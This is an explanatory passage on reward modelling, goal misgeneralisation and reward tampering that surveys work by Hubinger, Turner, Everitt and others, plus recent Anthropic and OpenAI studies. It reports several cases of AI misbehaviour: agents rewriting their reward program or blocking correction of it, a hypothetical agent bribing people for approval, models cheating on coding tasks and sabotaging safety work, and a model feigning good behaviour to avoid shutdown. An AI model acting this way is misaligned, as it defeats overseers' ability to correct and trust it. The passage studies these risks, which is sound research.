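In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) applies both questions to reward modelling. The outer question is whether people would like an agent that tried to maximise the learned reward. The inner question is how training can guarantee that the agent tries to do that. His version of the proposal has people inspect the internal workings of the agent as well as the reward model, so it drops the plan to check one small part and leave the agent opaque. It also trains the agent to stop when it meets a situation too unlike its training. Stopping would have prevented the CoinRun failure if the agent had recognised a moved coin as unfamiliar,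 but it would also confine the agent to a narrow range of tasks, which Hubinger considers a major drawback.

### Reward as a training signal

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that people misunderstand what reward does. On his account, reward is a signal that the training process uses to change the agent, and there is no general reason for the agent to adopt it as a goal. The simplest rule for training a policy by reinforcement shows what he means:

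Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the policy's parameters and Δθ is the change that training makes to them. The last term is the direction of change in θ that would make action a more probable in situation s, α is a small step size, and R is the reward that followed. If the character moved right and later earned 10 points, the rule makes moving right more probable on similar screens. Practical methods are more elaborate but use the reward in much the same way, to determine how strongly to reinforce what the agent just did. The reward carries no information about why the agent did it. Developers can delete the reward function after training without changing the policy's behavior.

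Seen this way, the CoinRun result is unsurprising, because moving right led to reward and training strengthened whatever in the network produced moves to the right. Even a correct estimate of future reward might not have helped. The CoinRun agents learned a policy together with a critic, which estimates future reward, and Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going. Although the reward was for the coin, the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, and the policy trained on its estimates had learned to go right.

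If Turner is right, an error in the reward model is less alarming in one respect. Training reinforces only what the agent does, so an exploit it never tries in training doesn't change the policy. But verification is also less reassuring, because a proof that maximising a reward would be good doesn't establish what training on that reward will produce. Leike and colleagues partly anticipated this when they acknowledged that a reward model might have to suit a particular agent's weaknesses, for example by steering it away from unsafe states, rather than only capture what people want.

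Despite this argument, an agent might still come to care about its reward. The goal "get a high score" fits every training situation as well as the intended goal does, and it keeps working when the tasks change. An agent that understands how developers train it could learn that goal or one close to it. Shah and colleagues imagine a programming agent that learns to make people click the button that accepts its code. At first, the best way to get clicks is to write useful code. Once the agent knows much more about the world, bribery works better. They call the story quite implausible as written but know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face the month before seemed mainly to be trying to understand the evaluation's scorer.

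### Agents that plan with the reward model

An agent can avoid much of this problem by consulting the reward function whenever it acts. Suppose a CoinRun agent uses an accurate simulation of the game to compare running to the end, which earns 0 points, with stopping at the coin halfway, which earns 10. It goes to the coin, wherever the coin is, because it chooses between plans by their reward and not by habits that used to earn reward. LeCun's architecture works on this principle. If the reward function is correct, the world model is good and the search is thorough, the agent is unlikely to pursue a goal other than the reward it was given.

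The agent then also inherits every mistake in the reward function. For example, a reward model might wrongly give 50 points to a garbled screen that appears only after a long, peculiar series of jumps. An agent trained in the usual way may never stumble on that series, in which case the error doesn't affect it. A planner whose world model can predict the garbled screen will head for it as soon as its search finds a way there, even if no agent has ever seen it. Planning therefore makes the reward model's accuracy in unfamiliar situations much more important.

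The ambiguity about the coin can also arise in the reward model. If people compared only clips in which the coin lay at the right end, a learned reward model might give points for reaching the right end, and the planner would run there. The checkers are still better off, because they can show the reward model a picture with the coin in the middle and read off the score.

In practice, planners also rely on learned parts. The critic can make the errors that Byrnes described, and the fast policy in LeCun's design can misgeneralise like any other trained policy.

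### Reward tampering

An agent that does pursue reward poses a different danger, because the reward model runs on a computer that a capable agent may be able to reach. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering with the reward function, including the feedback that trains it, from tampering with its inputs, such as by placing a lamp next to a thermostat's sensor. As a real example of the first kind, they cite experiments in which scientists wired a button to the pleasure centre of rats' brains. The rats soon pressed it so obsessively that they forgot to eat and sleep.

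Everitt and colleagues use a small grid world containing rocks and diamonds. At each step, the reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Suppose there are three rocks and one diamond, and the agent can rewrite the reward program so that each rock adds a point.

| Plan | Reward the agent would receive per step | Score under the present function |
|---|---|---|
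| Bring in the diamond | +1 | +1 |
| Rewrite the program, then bring in three rocks | +3 | −3 |

An agent that maximises the reward it will receive chooses to rewrite the program. Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that judges every future by its current reward function, even if a different function will be running by then. This agent scores three rocks in the goal area at −3, so rewriting the program gains it nothing. LeCun's planner is roughly this kind of agent, since it scores predicted states with a fixed module.

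This agent can still resist correction. Suppose the designers realise they wanted rocks after all and plan to update the program next week. If the agent foresees that it will then start carrying rocks, it scores that future badly by its present function and has a reason to block the update. It loses this reason if it plans as if its present function will never change. It then has no incentive to cause or prevent the update, though it may begin projects that it abandons afterwards.

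Everitt and colleagues reach such conclusions by drawing diagrams of what can influence what. Changing the reward function can be a means to an end only if a chain of causes runs from the agent's action, through the reward function, to the quantity the agent maximises. If the design breaks every such chain, the incentive disappears, however capable the agent becomes. That is an unusually strong kind of guarantee, and it depends on several assumptions:

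- The agent really maximises the quantity in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues say that they address only outer alignment, so a policy that has learned some other goal falls outside the result.
- The diagram includes every route by which the agent's actions can affect its objective.
- The agent can predict future states and apply its present reward function to them. An agent that learns only from the rewards it receives, as the rats did, doesn't work this way.
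- The present reward function is worth keeping. The agent will protect or pursue a bad one just as consistently.

The result is also limited to incentives. An agent with no reason to alter its reward function could still overwrite it as a side effect of something else. Addressing tampering with the function's inputs requires further design principles. Everitt and colleagues provide these, and argue that the principles together can remove the incentives to tamper with both the function and its inputs.

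### Behaviour that spreads beyond the rewarded tasks

The agents described so far learned goals that stopped matching the reward when the situation changed. Researchers have recently studied larger changes in language models, where training on one kind of task alters a model's behaviour on tasks that the reward never covered.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, summarises a worrying result that Anthropic researchers published in November 2025. The Anthropic team taught models about ways to cheat on rewards, then trained them on tasks where cheating was possible. The models reliably learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, they also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work.

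That study isn't a case of goal misgeneralisation, because the reward was wrong, but it does suggest that a reward model's errors can worsen an agent's behaviour beyond the tasks on which they occur. The Anthropic team reduced the wider misbehaviour by changing the training instructions. Related work had shown that a model told to misbehave during training is less likely to misbehave later, when nobody tells it to. If a model can learn different things from the same rewarded act depending on its instructions, the reward function alone isn't enough to predict what it will learn.

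Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether good behaviour also spreads. They wrote realistic conversations in twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering, to exercise fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Each conversation had its own written criteria for a good answer. They replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning with this material and compared the model with one that had received the same amount of ordinary training. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

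In a stricter experiment, the 5 per cent consisted only of conversations about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests, many of which had little to do with medicine. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose substantially, from 13.6 to 40.0 per cent, though it still cheated a great deal. Rewarding good conduct in one field made the model behave better in others, which is the opposite of the Anthropic result.

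The improvement came from the reward rather than the conversations. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions, none of ten representative tests improved significantly, compared with seven under the original reward. So the content of a reward can affect a model's behavior far beyond the training tasks, which is encouraging for anyone working on a better reward model.

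Part of the improvement could come from caution. The model refused 23.9 per cent of requests in the alignment tests, up from 13.2, and 2.7 per cent of everyday requests, up from 1.5. But where neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. It improved on 14 of 16 tests based on real use of OpenAI's products, though by a smaller average of 3.6 points.

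The researchers also tried to undo the good behaviour. A prompt asking for bad medical guidance lowered the ordinary model's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, and the new model's from 0.455 to about 0.336. Further training on harmful medical advice also did less damage to the new model's conduct outside medicine. This second result is weaker evidence, because the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, and any long reinforcement learning might make behaviour harder to change.

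Many of the tests were OpenAI's own, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that tests of honesty in different fields may all depend on one underlying tendency. They regard that as part of their hypothesis. If a model has a few broad dispositions, developers might instil good ones with a modest amount of well-chosen reward. However, an agent that had learned only to look good to graders could also score well on most of these tests. Shah and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a model with a different goal behaves perfectly throughout training because it expects developers to shut it down otherwise.
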